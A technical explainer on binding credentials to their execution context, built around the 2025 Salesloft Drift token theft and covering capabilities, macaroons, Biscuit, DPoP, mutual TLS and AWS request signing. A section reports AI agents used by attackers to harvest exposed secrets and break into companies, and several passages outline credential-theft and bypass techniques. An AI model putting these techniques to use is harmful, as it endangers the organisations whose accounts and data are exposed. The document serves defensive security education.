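# Binding credentials to their execution context so that stolen ones do not work elsewhere

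## Why a stolen credential works anywhere, and what binding changes

A credential is data, such as a token, cookie, key or certificate, that gives its user access to a computer system. Most credentials are short strings of characters, so anyone who can read one can copy it, and most services treat the copy exactly as they treat the original. With context binding, a service accepts a credential only with proof of its execution context, which is the checkable facts about where the sender is using it (the key, device, machine, software, workload or network). A thief who copies a bound credential still has to produce something the copy does not contain, such as a private key locked inside a chip.

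### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many of the companies that use it connect it to Salesforce, a hosted database for sales and support where they keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account at another service without knowing the password. After an administrator approves the connection once, Salesforce gives Drift an access token, which Drift attaches to each request, and a refresh token, which Drift exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

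In August 2025 an attacker obtained these tokens for a large number of Drift's customers at once. Google's threat-intelligence group, in its advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the campaign from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August and labels the attacker UNC6395. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each database, then retrieved users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and last logins, and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for more credentials: access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), passwords, and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Support cases can contain such credentials because people paste them in when they ask for help.

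Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August. Eight days later Google widened its warning, telling Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The damage is usually put at over 700 organisations. Google's team gave that figure to the trade publication The Hacker News as a count of "potentially impacted" organisations, so it does not measure confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers.

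Larsen and colleagues say that the attack involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Of the twenty attacker network addresses they list, eighteen are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the other two belong to the cloud hosts DigitalOcean and AWS. A sales chatbot has no business reason to fetch customer records through Tor, but Salesforce's servers accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

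### Issuers, holders, tokens and keys

Every use of a credential involves three parties. The issuer creates the credential and decides what it allows. The holder stores it and sends it with requests. The relying party is the service that receives each request and decides whether to grant it. In the Drift case, Salesforce was both issuer and relying party, and Drift was the holder. The companies whose data leaked did not hold the token, so they could not have guarded it.

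A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, like a cloakroom ticket, because the relying party checks the token and not the person presenting it. The cookie that keeps a browser logged in usually works the same way, so a second login factor does not protect it from being stolen after login. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises research by the security firm Huntress on one such campaign between July and September 2026. The attackers captured Microsoft 365 session tokens after users had passed the second factor, replayed them from rented servers, and compromised 97 accounts at 79 organisations.

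A capability is a credential that both names a resource and grants specific rights to it, such as a link that lets anyone who opens it edit one document. A username and password only establish who someone is, and the service looks up that person's rights separately. Capabilities make it practical to grant narrow rights, but a capability that is also a bearer token is as easy to steal as any other bearer token.

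Binding depends on key pairs. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner computes a digital signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that exact message with the matching private key, but seeing the signature does not help them sign a different message. A relying party can therefore test whether a sender has the private key without receiving it, which it cannot do with a password.

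A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that an algorithm computes from data of any size. Changing one character of the data produces an unrelated hash, and with a sound algorithm nobody can feasibly construct two inputs that share a hash. A hash can therefore identify a whole program, so if the software on a server hashes to the expected value, it is the expected software.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and records hashes of the software a machine has loaded. It can sign with a private key that never leaves the chip, so an intruder who copies the whole disk does not get the key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. This isolation is meant to prevent even the host's operator from reading or altering that memory. A program can generate and use a key inside a TEE,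 which matters when a customer's secrets are on a cloud company's machine.

### The acceptance rule

With these parts in hand, the rule for a fully bound credential is short. A relying party accepts a request only if all of the following hold:

1. The token is genuine. A trusted issuer made it, nobody has altered it, and it has neither expired nor been revoked.
2. The request lies within the rights that the token grants.
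3. The sender proves possession of the bound key, the private key to which the issuer tied the token.
4. The context of that key meets the relying party's policy: for example, the key sits in the TPM of a company laptop, or in a TEE running an approved program.
5. The proof is fresh, made for this request or session and not a recording of an earlier one.

A service that receives a bearer token checks only that the token is genuine and that it permits the request. The requests that came through Tor carried genuine tokens and were for records that Drift had permission to read, so they passed both checks.

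Each of the remaining conditions is weak on its own. Proof of possession, a fresh signature with the bound key, shows that the sender can use the key but not that nobody else can, since someone may have copied it from a configuration file. For proof of context, a machine can demonstrate its state to a distant party by remote attestation, in which the hardware signs hashes of the loaded software. But if nothing connects that attestation to the key behind the request, it may describe a different machine. Freshness matters because an eavesdropper can record signatures and resend them. The relying party usually guards against this by sending a random number for the sender to sign or by refusing signatures with an old timestamp.

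Few deployed systems check everything on the list. Some tie a token to a key but have no policy about where the key is stored. Others restrict a token to certain network addresses and use no key. Even this crude check would have blocked the requests from Tor if the permitted addresses had been Drift's own. It is a much weaker defence when the thief can send traffic through the permitted network.

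### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can target each part of the rule. The easiest attack is to copy the token. A possession check stops this because the copied token arrives without a valid signature, so the relying party refuses it wherever the thief is.

The thief may then try to steal the key too, and signing offers no protection if the private key is stored in a file beside the token. An AWS access key, for example, comes with a secret that the client uses to sign each request but never sends over the network. UNC6395 searched the customer records it stole from Salesforce for these keys, because anyone who finds the secret in a support ticket can sign requests as well as its owner can. (AWS uses one shared secret here instead of a key pair, but a copied private key would be equally useful to a thief.) To prevent this, the key must be kept in hardware that will not export it,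 and the issuer must know that it is before binding a token to it.

If an attacker cannot use the token or the key elsewhere, they can still try to deceive the relying party about the context. They can relay genuine evidence from a sound machine and present it as evidence about a different one. They can also forge evidence of a state the machine was never in, by extracting the hardware's signing key or tampering with what the hardware measures. Binding alone does not prevent either attack. Whether relaying works depends on how tightly the protocol ties the evidence to the key and the connection, and whether forging works depends on how well the chip resists extraction and tampering.

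Another, less technical way around a context check is to get one's own context approved, for example by enrolling a device. The attackers in Trent's summary registered at least 48 devices in their victims' Microsoft directories. A device that a thief has enrolled can pass a device check without forging anything, so accepting only enrolled devices is no more secure than the procedure for enrolling them.

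Finally, the attacker can act from inside the valid context. Malicious code running on the right machine, under the right account, can get a signature from the TPM. The request then meets every condition in the rule and goes through. Binding is not designed to stop this, because the relying party has nothing left to check that would distinguish the intruder's program from the owner's. A token with few rights and a short lifetime can help. Binding also still limits the intruder, who has to work through the compromised machine, where its owner may notice, and who loses access once the owner shuts them out.

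Binding would have made the theft from Drift's customers harder and probably more visible, but it might not have prevented it. The effect depends on how the attacker got the tokens, which Larsen and colleagues, writing early in the forensic investigation, do not say. If the attacker had only the tokens, a possession check at Salesforce would have stopped the campaign at its first query. If the attacker controlled the servers that stored the tokens, a key kept in a file there would have been stolen too, while a key in hardware would have forced the attacker to send the queries for hundreds of companies through Drift's own machines.

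### AI agents that hunt for credentials

AI agents now search for stray credentials, as people long have, and use the ones they find. One agent targeted the AI company Perplexity for about two weeks in October and November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), it was trying to get AWS credentials or service tokens that could call two of the latest frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several providers. A thief with such a credential can use an expensive model at the victim's expense.

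The operator created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October. After some quiet reconnaissance, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November, peaking at more than 200 a second. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, switching to a new account whenever it hit a rate limit. It guessed 28,000 routes into Perplexity's API and made 3,681 attempts to find secrets and configuration files in Amazon S3 storage.

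It also tried to trick Perplexity's servers into querying an internal AWS address from which a cloud machine collects its own credentials. One method used a domain name that pointed to a harmless public address during the security check and to the internal address when the request went out. This failed because Perplexity's software checked the address as it connected. Access to that internal service already depends partly on context, since only something on the machine can reach it. But the credentials it hands out work elsewhere by default, so a single misdirected request can be enough to give a thief credentials to use on another machine.

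By Perplexity's own account, everything the agent tried against the company failed, and the defences that stopped it were address checks and permission checks, not bound credentials. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, describes what Perplexity found in files that the attacker had left exposed on a server. At one company, the agent found a customer's OAuth token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the current code, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. The files also show that the system was persistent. One worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks for itself over 19.5 hours, and later tasks returned to 19 of the 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends.

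Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers used an AI framework called ARTEX to search the code-hosting site GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the strings with which an application identifies itself. Their agents then acted as those applications inside the victims' organisations. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that, from 28 October, sign-ins to various organisations' cloud accounts came from a single network address, using application credentials that were still valid. Again, nothing tied the credentials to the applications' own machines.

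Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, reports Microsoft's finding that one agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. The Drift tokens remained valid for twelve days after the campaign began. Shorter lifetimes would help against old leaks, and the token in the repository's history would have been useless had it expired in an hour. They would help much less against an agent that needs five minutes. Revocation can also come too late, since somebody must first notice the theft, whereas a possession check rejects a copied token the first time anyone presents it.

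## Capabilities that carry conditions on their use

A relying party can enforce only the conditions it knows about. The credential itself can carry these conditions, provided that the holder cannot edit them. Designers came to this idea through capabilities, which were first used inside single computers. Capabilities needed no conditions there because a thief could not copy them.

### Capabilities in a kernel and on a network

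In the design Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in the mid-1960s, every running program has a list of the capabilities it holds. *Early Capability Architectures* explains that when a program starts another, it can give the new program only capabilities from its own list. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the lists. In the version that the University of New South Wales (2002) taught in its operating-systems course, a program refers to a capability only by its position in the list, and the kernel does all the copying between lists. A program gains nothing by learning that another program's file is "number 4", because number 4 on its own list is something else. A classical capability is therefore an unforgeable reference that its holder can pass on freely.

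A capability sent across a network has to be ordinary data, which no kernel protects. Amoeba, a distributed operating system of the 1980s, used bit strings that nobody could feasibly guess. Such capabilities are called "sparse", because valid strings are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, or "password capabilities", because knowing the string is enough to use one. They are bearer tokens, protected only by secrecy. Cloud Atomic Lab (2018) describes the modern form as a random 256-bit number that the server compares with the one it has on file. The first drawback it lists is that a holder may present the number to the wrong party.

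Secrets in memory are also harder to keep than they once were. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that became public in 2018, let a program read memory it has no right to read. Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, asked a mailing list of capability designers to compare the available types. One of them, Jonathan Shapiro, replied that because of these flaws, secret numbers held in unprotected memory may no longer be viable as capabilities. He added that an attacker could read the bits of a capability in KeyKOS, a capability operating system from the 1980s, in the same way, but no operation turns those bits back into something the kernel will accept. Gernot Heiser, another operating-system researcher, answered that processors can close the leak by partitioning or clearing their internal state between programs. That would still leave more ordinary leaks, such as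 a secret link in a log file or a forwarded email.

### Li Gong's identity-based capabilities

With classical capabilities, Li Gong objected, "the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access". Gong (1989), in *A secure identity-based capability system*, therefore put the holder's identity into the capability, so that the system could monitor, control and record each transfer. Sandhu and Suri (1993), in *A distributed capability-based architecture for the Transform model*, extended the design and spelled out the check value, which they call a seal:

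```
seal = f(holder, object, rights, seed)
```

Here f is a public one-way function, such as a hash, and the seed is a secret random number that the server keeps for each object. The capability consists of the object's name, the rights and the seal.

Suppose Alice holds a capability to read a report, and Mallory copies it. Every request must carry the sender's digital signature. If Mallory signs under his own name, the server computes f(Mallory, report, read, seed), and the result does not match the seal. If he gives Alice's name, the seal matches, but he cannot produce her signature. The server therefore needs to check both the seal and the signature.

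To share the report with Bob, Alice asks the server, which checks its policy and either refuses or computes a new seal containing Bob's name. The server always has a record of who has access. To revoke someone's access, it can replace the seed, which invalidates every capability for that object, and send new capabilities to the remaining holders. When there are many holders, Sandhu and Suri's server instead adds the revoked person to a list that it checks on every request. However, Alice cannot share anything without contacting the server, and the server must have a name for everyone she might want to share with.

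The same structure can hold other conditions, but they bind the holder only if the check value covers them. *Capability-based Access Control Delegation Model on the Federated IoT Network* (Anggorojati, Mahalle and colleagues, 2012) adapts Gong's scheme for networks of small devices and adds a context field that limits such things as time, location and level of trust. Its formula for the check value includes the holder, the object and the rights, but not the context field. Going by the formula alone, a holder could delete the limits and the check value would still match.

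### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that protects all its conditions, called "caveats", and lets any holder add more without contacting the issuer. The token uses HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value.

The issuer picks a secret root key K and a public identifier for the token. The first signature is the HMAC of the identifier under K, and each later signature is the HMAC of the new condition, with the previous signature as the key. (These "signatures" come from shared secrets, not key pairs.) Take a customer database that issues a token with an expiry time to a company's token service. Before passing the token to the server that will use it, the token service adds that server's network and its public key, P:

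```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 8841")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "time < 18:00 UTC, 5 December 2026")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "sender's network = 192.0.2.0/24")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "request carries a fresh signature by key P")
```

The finished token contains the identifier, the three conditions in plain text, and s3, but not s0, s1 or s2. When a request arrives, the database uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. It then tests each condition against the request and refuses the request if any condition fails or is unrecognised.

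A thief who wants to drop the key condition has to present s2, and the only way to get s2 from s3 would be to run HMAC backwards. Changing the network requires s1, for the same reason. Adding a condition is easy, because the only key it takes is s3, which is in the token:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation = read")
```

Attenuation means deriving a weaker token by adding conditions to an existing one. Added conditions can never widen access, because every condition must hold. If a thief adds "time < 2030" to a token that expires on 5 December, it still expires on that date.

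A condition protects only the copies made after it was added. The token service in the example still has the version that ends in s1, which has no network or key condition, so anyone who steals it from there can use it anywhere until it expires. An issuer worried about such thefts has to add the key condition itself before sending out the token.

To enforce the key condition in Birgisson and colleagues' design, the service requires a digitally signed message that it can verify with P. The message must be fresh for each request, or a thief could copy it together with the token. With this check, the macaroon meets the first section's requirement for proof of possession. Without a key condition, it is still a bearer token, though it works in fewer places.

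The scheme takes little computation. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, compared with 458 microseconds for an RSA public-key signature. Checking a macaroon with four conditions added about half a millisecond to each web request. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for several versions of the construction and proves that they meet those definitions. Adoption has lagged. In a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) showed that OAuth's existing fields for scope, expiry and key binding can serve as conditions, but gave the lack of any standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

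### Conditions that a third party confirms

The database can check the time and the sender's network itself, but not whether a certain user is logged in at another company or whether a distant machine is running approved software. For such facts, a macaroon can require a second token, called a discharge, from a party that can check them.

In Birgisson and colleagues' example, a forum lets its user Bob read a file that it keeps with a storage service, on condition that a separate login service confirms who he is. The forum holds a macaroon for the file, whose current signature is s. It invents a random key r and encrypts it twice:

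```
c  = Encrypt(login service's key, r and "user = bob")
v  = Encrypt(s, r)
s' = HMAC(s, v and c)
```

Both encrypted values go into the macaroon as a new condition, and s' replaces s. Bob's browser sends c to the login service, which decrypts it, reads what it has to confirm, and asks Bob to log in. The login service then builds the discharge, a macaroon with c as its identifier and r as its root key. It can add conditions, for example that the discharge is valid for five minutes and from one network address. When the browser presents both tokens, the storage service recomputes s, uses it to decrypt v and get r, and verifies the discharge with r. The storage service never communicates with the login service or receives Bob's name. The forum chose the login service, so the forum has to trust it.

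Before sending the discharge, the browser replaces its signature with a hash of that signature and s'. Otherwise, a fraudulent site that tricked the browser into sending it the discharge could attach the discharge to its own macaroon. The random key r should also be new for each token, because every service that verifies a discharge learns r and could use it to forge discharges for any other macaroon that uses r.

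The third party can also be an attestation verifier, which checks a machine's signed evidence about its own state against expected values. The condition would then be "the machine runs approved software". The machine sends c and its evidence to the verifier and gets back a discharge that is valid for a few minutes. The database that receives the request does not need to handle TPMs or software hashes, and a machine that fails its next check gets no new discharge. But a thief who copies both the macaroon and the discharge can use them until the discharge expires. To prevent this, the verifier should add a key condition to the discharge, naming a key that it has confirmed is inside the machine it just checked.

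### Biscuit and public-key signatures

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verifying it requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also mint new tokens or strip conditions from old ones. A company with fifty services would have to give every service the root key or send every token to a central checker.

Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with key pairs that avoids this, and Biscuit, an open-source token format, works similarly. The issuer signs the first block of conditions with its private key. The block includes the public half of a new key pair, and the private half travels with the token. To add conditions, a holder writes another block containing the public half of another new pair, signs it with the private key that came with the token, and passes on only the newest private key. Someone who removes the last block is left with a private key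 that does not match the block before it. Any service can verify the whole chain with the issuer's public key, and breaking into one of those services does not let an intruder forge tokens.

The main objection in 2014 was speed, because generating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds in Birgisson and colleagues' tests. Biscuit uses elliptic-curve keys, which take a small fraction of a millisecond to generate.

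A Biscuit token's signatures do not protect it against theft. The token contains a private key for adding blocks, so a thief who copies the token also gets that key. As with a macaroon, protection has to come from a condition that names a separate key, which stays with the holder.

### The case for free delegation

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, count Gong's identity check among the "attempts to fix problems that do not exist". They point out that in most capability systems, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds a capability to reach Bob. A secret can therefore be kept from Bob without an identity check, by ensuring that nobody who has it can reach him. Revocation doesn't need an identity check either. Alice gives Bob a capability to a small forwarding program instead of the file, and when she tells the forwarder to stop, Bob and anyone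 he shared the capability with lose access.

Granting rights by name has another drawback, they argue, because the system needs an up-to-date register of everyone who might receive them. Programs start and stop too often for that, so in practice such systems register user accounts, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's rights. This leads to the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else's purpose. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user names that file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. If the user had been required to supply a capability for the output file, the trick would have failed, because the user had none for the billing file.

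Jerry Leichter objected to this defence. He admired *Capability Myths Demolished* but thought that it "cheats a bit" by meeting each objection with a new extension to the model. Frantz (2015) quotes and answers him in a mailing-list post with the same title. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, in effect replies that the model included these extensions from the start. Earlier proofs that capabilities could not support revocation considered only who holds which rights, and ignored what programs such as the forwarder do with them.

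Miller and colleagues concede that their argument about who can reach whom depends on a kernel or programming language that keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data. This is the more serious limit for stolen credentials, because the argument does not automatically hold for credentials that are themselves data, such as Amoeba's bit strings, signed certificates, OAuth tokens and macaroons. A holder can copy these to anyone, and they can leave by any route that data can take. The paper is also mainly about what holders choose to pass on, with little on theft.

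### A file and a helper

Suppose an editing program needs a helper, a conversion service that works for many customers, to turn one of Alice's spreadsheets into a PDF.

If storage grants rights by account name, Alice must give the helper's account access to the spreadsheet. Every job the helper runs can then read it, including a job for another customer who supplies the spreadsheet's name. If the helper instead logs in as Alice, it can read all her files. Miller and colleagues are right on this point. A signature check on each request would not help, because the helper's signature is valid in both cases.

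With a pure capability, the editor gives the helper the rights to read one spreadsheet and write one output file. Another customer has no capability for the spreadsheet, so they cannot direct the helper to it. On a single machine with a capability kernel, this is enough. Over the internet, however, the capability is a secret link, and if the helper writes it to a log, anyone who reads the log can open the spreadsheet.

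Explicit delegation gives both sides most of what they want. The helper makes a key pair for this one job and sends the editor the public key. The editor returns a token that lets the helper read this spreadsheet for the next ten minutes, provided each request is signed with the matching private key. A token copied from the log is useless without that private key, and nobody has to keep a register of names, because the key pair is used only for this job. Karp prefers to delegate this way for privacy, with a new key pair for each certificate, so that nobody can link one delegation to the next.

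If the editor's own token is a macaroon bound to the editor's key, adding the helper's key does not let the helper work alone. Conditions in a macaroon only accumulate, so each request would need both signatures. Three other methods do let the helper work alone. In Gong's scheme, the storage service issues a new token for the helper's key. In a chain of certificates, the editor signs a statement passing a narrower right to the helper's key, and the storage service checks each link. With macaroons, the issuer can make the editor's approval a third-party condition, and the editor writes a discharge that is valid only with the helper's signature. The last two methods need no call to the storage service at the time of delegation.

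A dishonest helper can defeat both approaches by reading the spreadsheet and sending its contents to anyone, or by signing requests on an outsider's behalf. The remedy, from Miller and colleagues' side of the argument, is to run the helper with no capability to reach anything except the two files.

With explicit delegation, the editor must have the recipient's public key before it can write the token. Alice therefore can't paste a link into a group chat for whoever wants the file, as she could with a bearer token. Every program in the chain also has to create keys and keep them safe.

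## Tying a token to a private key

An ordinary OAuth token isn't tied to a key, so anyone who copies it can use it. With two standards, DPoP and mutual TLS, the issuer ties the token to a hash of the public key or certificate of the client (the application that holds the token). The relying party then checks that the sender has the matching private key. With DPoP, the client signs every web request, while with mutual TLS it signs once, when it opens the encrypted connection.

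### DPoP step by step

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the method, which became the internet standard RFC 9449 in September 2023. It works as follows:

1. The client generates a key pair. It does not have to register the key anywhere first. An application in a web page can ask the browser for a key that it can sign with but not read.
2. The client asks the issuer for a token. Along with the one-time code that it received when the user approved access, it sends a DPoP proof, which is a short signed document containing the public key. The issuer checks the signature with that public key and so knows that the sender has the private key.
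3. The issuer hashes the public key and writes the result, called a thumbprint, into the token. If the token is only a random string, the issuer keeps the thumbprint on file and the relying party asks for it.
4. The client sends the token with each call, together with a new proof signed for that call alone.

Each field of the proof stops a particular attack:

| Field | Contents | Attack it stops |
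|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The fixed value "dpop+jwt" | Passing off another document signed with the same key as a proof |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm, which must use a key pair | Sending a proof with no signature, or with one made from a shared secret |
| `jwk` | The client's public key | Signing with some other key, whose thumbprint will not match the token's |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, such as 96 random bits | Sending the same proof twice |
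| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as GET (read) or DELETE | Using a proof for reading a record to delete it |
| `htu` | The address, without anything after a question mark | Using the proof at another address, as a dishonest service that received it might |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using an old proof |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token (in calls only, not in token requests) | Combining the proof with a different token |
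| `nonce` | A recent unpredictable value from the server, if it has supplied one | Signing proofs in advance for later use |

Here is the example call from the standard, with the long values cut short:

```
GET /protectedresource
Host: resource.example.org
Authorization: DPoP Kz~8mXK1...
DPoP: (signed proof with these fields)
    typ = dpop+jwt
    alg = ES256
    jwk = l8tFrhx-...
    jti = e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB
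    htm = GET
    htu = resource.example.org/protectedresource
    iat = 1562262618
    ath = fUHyO2r2...
```

The time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 17:50:18 UTC on 4 July 2019, two seconds after the client signed its token request. The relying party checks the signature with the enclosed public key, then compares the method and address in the proof with those of the request. It checks that the proof is recent and, if it keeps a list of identifiers, that this one is new. It hashes the token it received and checks that the result is fUHyO2r2... Finally, it hashes the public key and checks that the result is 0ZcOCORZ..., the thumbprint to which the issuer tied this token.

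Suppose a thief finds the token Kz~8mXK1... in a log file. If they send it without a proof, a relying party that supports DPoP must refuse it. If they sign a proof with their own key pair, the signature is valid but the key's thumbprint does not match the one tied to the token. If they put the client's public key in the proof, they cannot produce a valid signature without the client's private key. They also cannot change the thumbprint tied to the token, because it is stored in the issuer's records or, in other tokens, protected by the issuer's signature.

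A stolen token is still dangerous at a service that does not support DPoP, because the service ignores the thumbprint and will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Fett and colleagues allow this so that a company can upgrade its services one at a time, but the company is protected only at the services that check the thumbprint.

A thief who captures the one-time code before the issuer has created the token may be able to redeem it with their own key and receive a token bound to that key. To prevent this, the client can send its key's thumbprint when it first asks for the user's approval. The issuer will then refuse the code from anyone with a different key.

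For applications on phones or in browsers, the issuer also binds the refresh token to the DPoP key. It does not do this for applications that have their own login with the issuer, typically those on company servers, because the login already restricts who can use the refresh token. But if that login is a password-like secret stored beside the refresh token, a thief who copies both can request a new access token and have the issuer bind it to the thief's own key.

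### Mutual TLS

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate that contains its public key and signs part of the opening exchange. With mutual TLS, the client does the same. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues use mutual TLS to bind access tokens to the client's certificate in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705).

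When the client requests a token over such a connection, the issuer writes a hash of the client's certificate into the token. The client must present the same certificate on every connection where it uses the token, and the relying party refuses the request if the hashes differ. Copying the certificate does not help a thief, because the thief cannot sign with its private key. The client can issue its own certificate, since the relying party only needs to know that the key is the same as before.

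TLS protects everything sent over the connection from alteration, including the body of each request, and there is no separate proof for anyone to copy and resend. However, browsers tend to interrupt the user with a menu of certificates when a server asks for one. The server has to ask before it has seen the token, so operators usually require certificates for an entire host name or not at all. When a client renews its certificate, its access tokens stop working and it has to get new ones.

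The bigger problem is that many services end the TLS connection at a proxy, such as a load balancer that spreads requests over several servers. Only the proxy receives the client's certificate directly, so it has to pass the certificate to the application, usually in an extra HTTP header (a labelled line at the top of the request). Campbell and colleagues leave it to operators to do this securely. If the application accepts that header from any sender, a thief can paste in the victim's certificate and pass the check without the private key. To prevent this, the proxy must delete any copy of the header in incoming requests, and the application must accept requests only from the proxy.

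A client-side proxy, such as one a company uses to inspect its employees' web traffic, breaks the method completely because it opens its own connection to the server and cannot sign with the client's key. A DPoP proof passes through both kinds of proxy because it is an ordinary header, but whoever runs the proxy can read both the token and the proof.

An earlier standard, Token Binding, tried to tie tokens and cookies to the TLS connection without certificates. The browser created a key pair for each website and signed a value that both ends derived from the connection's encryption keys, so a signature copied from one connection was useless on another. This required changes to browsers, servers' TLS software and any proxy that ended the connection, and each change was of little use without the others. Google removed its experimental support from Chrome in 2018, the year the standard came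 out. Fett and colleagues cite the lack of support for Token Binding as one reason for designing DPoP, which an application can use without changing the browser's TLS software.

### Weaknesses and countermeasures

In DPoP, the client writes the time into its own proof, so anyone who controls the client can sign proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, where the bank's audit controls do not apply. A malicious script in a web page can do the same, even if the browser stops it from reading the key. A relying party that receives such a proof therefore cannot tell whether the sender has the key.

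A server can prevent anyone from signing proofs far in advance by requiring a nonce that nobody can predict. It refuses the client's first request and sends a nonce with the refusal. The client then signs a new proof containing the nonce and tries again. After that, the server can include the next nonce in its normal replies, so the extra round trip is rarely needed. Once the server has sent a nonce, it must refuse proofs without one, or an attacker could leave it out.

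Nonces are optional. Without them, an attacker who steals an access token and a supply of signed proofs can use them only until the token expires. Each proof contains the token's hash, so proofs can't be signed in advance for a token that doesn't exist yet. If the attacker also stole the refresh token and a proof for using it, they can get a new access token, but none of their proofs will contain its hash. Services that don't use nonces should keep access tokens short-lived.

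Someone who captures a token together with its proof, for instance from a proxy's log, can resend both to the same address while the proof is still fresh. Fett and colleagues want servers to accept a proof for only seconds or minutes. The server can also remember the identifiers of recent proofs and refuse repeats. At 1,000 requests a second and a window of 60 seconds, it has to remember 60,000 identifiers, which takes only about two megabytes if it stores a 32-byte hash of each. Refusing repeats is harder when many servers answer for the same address, because each has to know immediately which proofs the others have accepted. A server can also put its own clock time in the nonce, which lets it use a short window even if the client's clock is wrong.

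A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, the other headers, or the part of the address after a question mark. An attacker who controls a proxy could hold back a request for `/customers?id=17` and use its proof to ask for customer 18, or change the amount in a payment. Fett and colleagues left these parts out deliberately because two programs can write the same request in slightly different ways, which makes it difficult to get both sides to agree on one form to sign. They rely on TLS to protect these parts, but that protection ends where a proxy decrypts the request. A service that needs more protection can require the proof to include a hash of the body.

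Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS helps if a thief can copy the private key from a readable file. The countermeasure is to keep the key in a store that never exports it, such as a browser's protected key store or a security chip.

Malicious code in a web page can also start a new login in the background and bind the resulting token to a key the attacker controls. If the user is already logged in, this may not require a click, and the attacker can then use the token on another machine after the user has closed the page. Neither a nonce nor a protected key prevents this, so the site has to keep such code out, for example by telling the browser which scripts the page may run.

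### Signing the request instead of sending a token

A DPoP client still sends a token, and a stolen token works at any service that fails to check the key. With request signing, the client doesn't have to send a reusable secret. It sends the name of its key and a signature over the request, and the service looks up what the key's owner may do.

AWS has long worked this way. The client puts the request into a standard form made up of the method, the path, the query, chosen headers and a hash of the body. It then signs a hash of that form with a key that it derives from its secret access key, using HMAC, the keyed hash on which macaroons are also built:

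```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
k2 = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3 = HMAC(k2, "s3")
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, time, scope and hash of the request)
```

A server that checks S3 storage requests in one region needs only k4. An intruder who steals k4 from it can sign requests for that customer, day, service and region, but cannot derive the secret from it. AWS generally refuses requests more than a few minutes old. Since the signature normally covers the query and the body, someone who captures a request can repeat it during those minutes but not change it.

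AWS also lets customers sign requests in advance. A customer can sign a link to a stored file that works for up to seven days for anyone who has it. The link is convenient for sharing a download, but it is again a bearer credential, though a narrow one.

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421, published in 2024) is a general standard for the same idea. It also works with key pairs, in which case the relying party stores nothing that a thief could use to sign. The sender lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and can leave out headers that proxies tend to rewrite. To cover the body, it puts a hash of the body in a header and signs that header. A careless sender might sign only the HTTP method, so the relying party has to decide which parts it requires and refuse signatures that cover less.

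*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens* (Richer and Parecki, 2026), a July draft, proposes using these signatures to bind OAuth tokens to keys. As in DPoP, the client would send a token, but the client's signature could also cover the request's body and query.

### Adoption in 2026

The current security guidance for OAuth, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, January 2025), by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, recommends but does not require that servers bind access tokens to a key, using a method such as mutual TLS or DPoP. Its rules are stricter for refresh tokens issued to applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those in browsers. The issuer must either bind these tokens to a key or replace them at every use, so that a second attempt to use an old one reveals a theft. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives developers the same advice.

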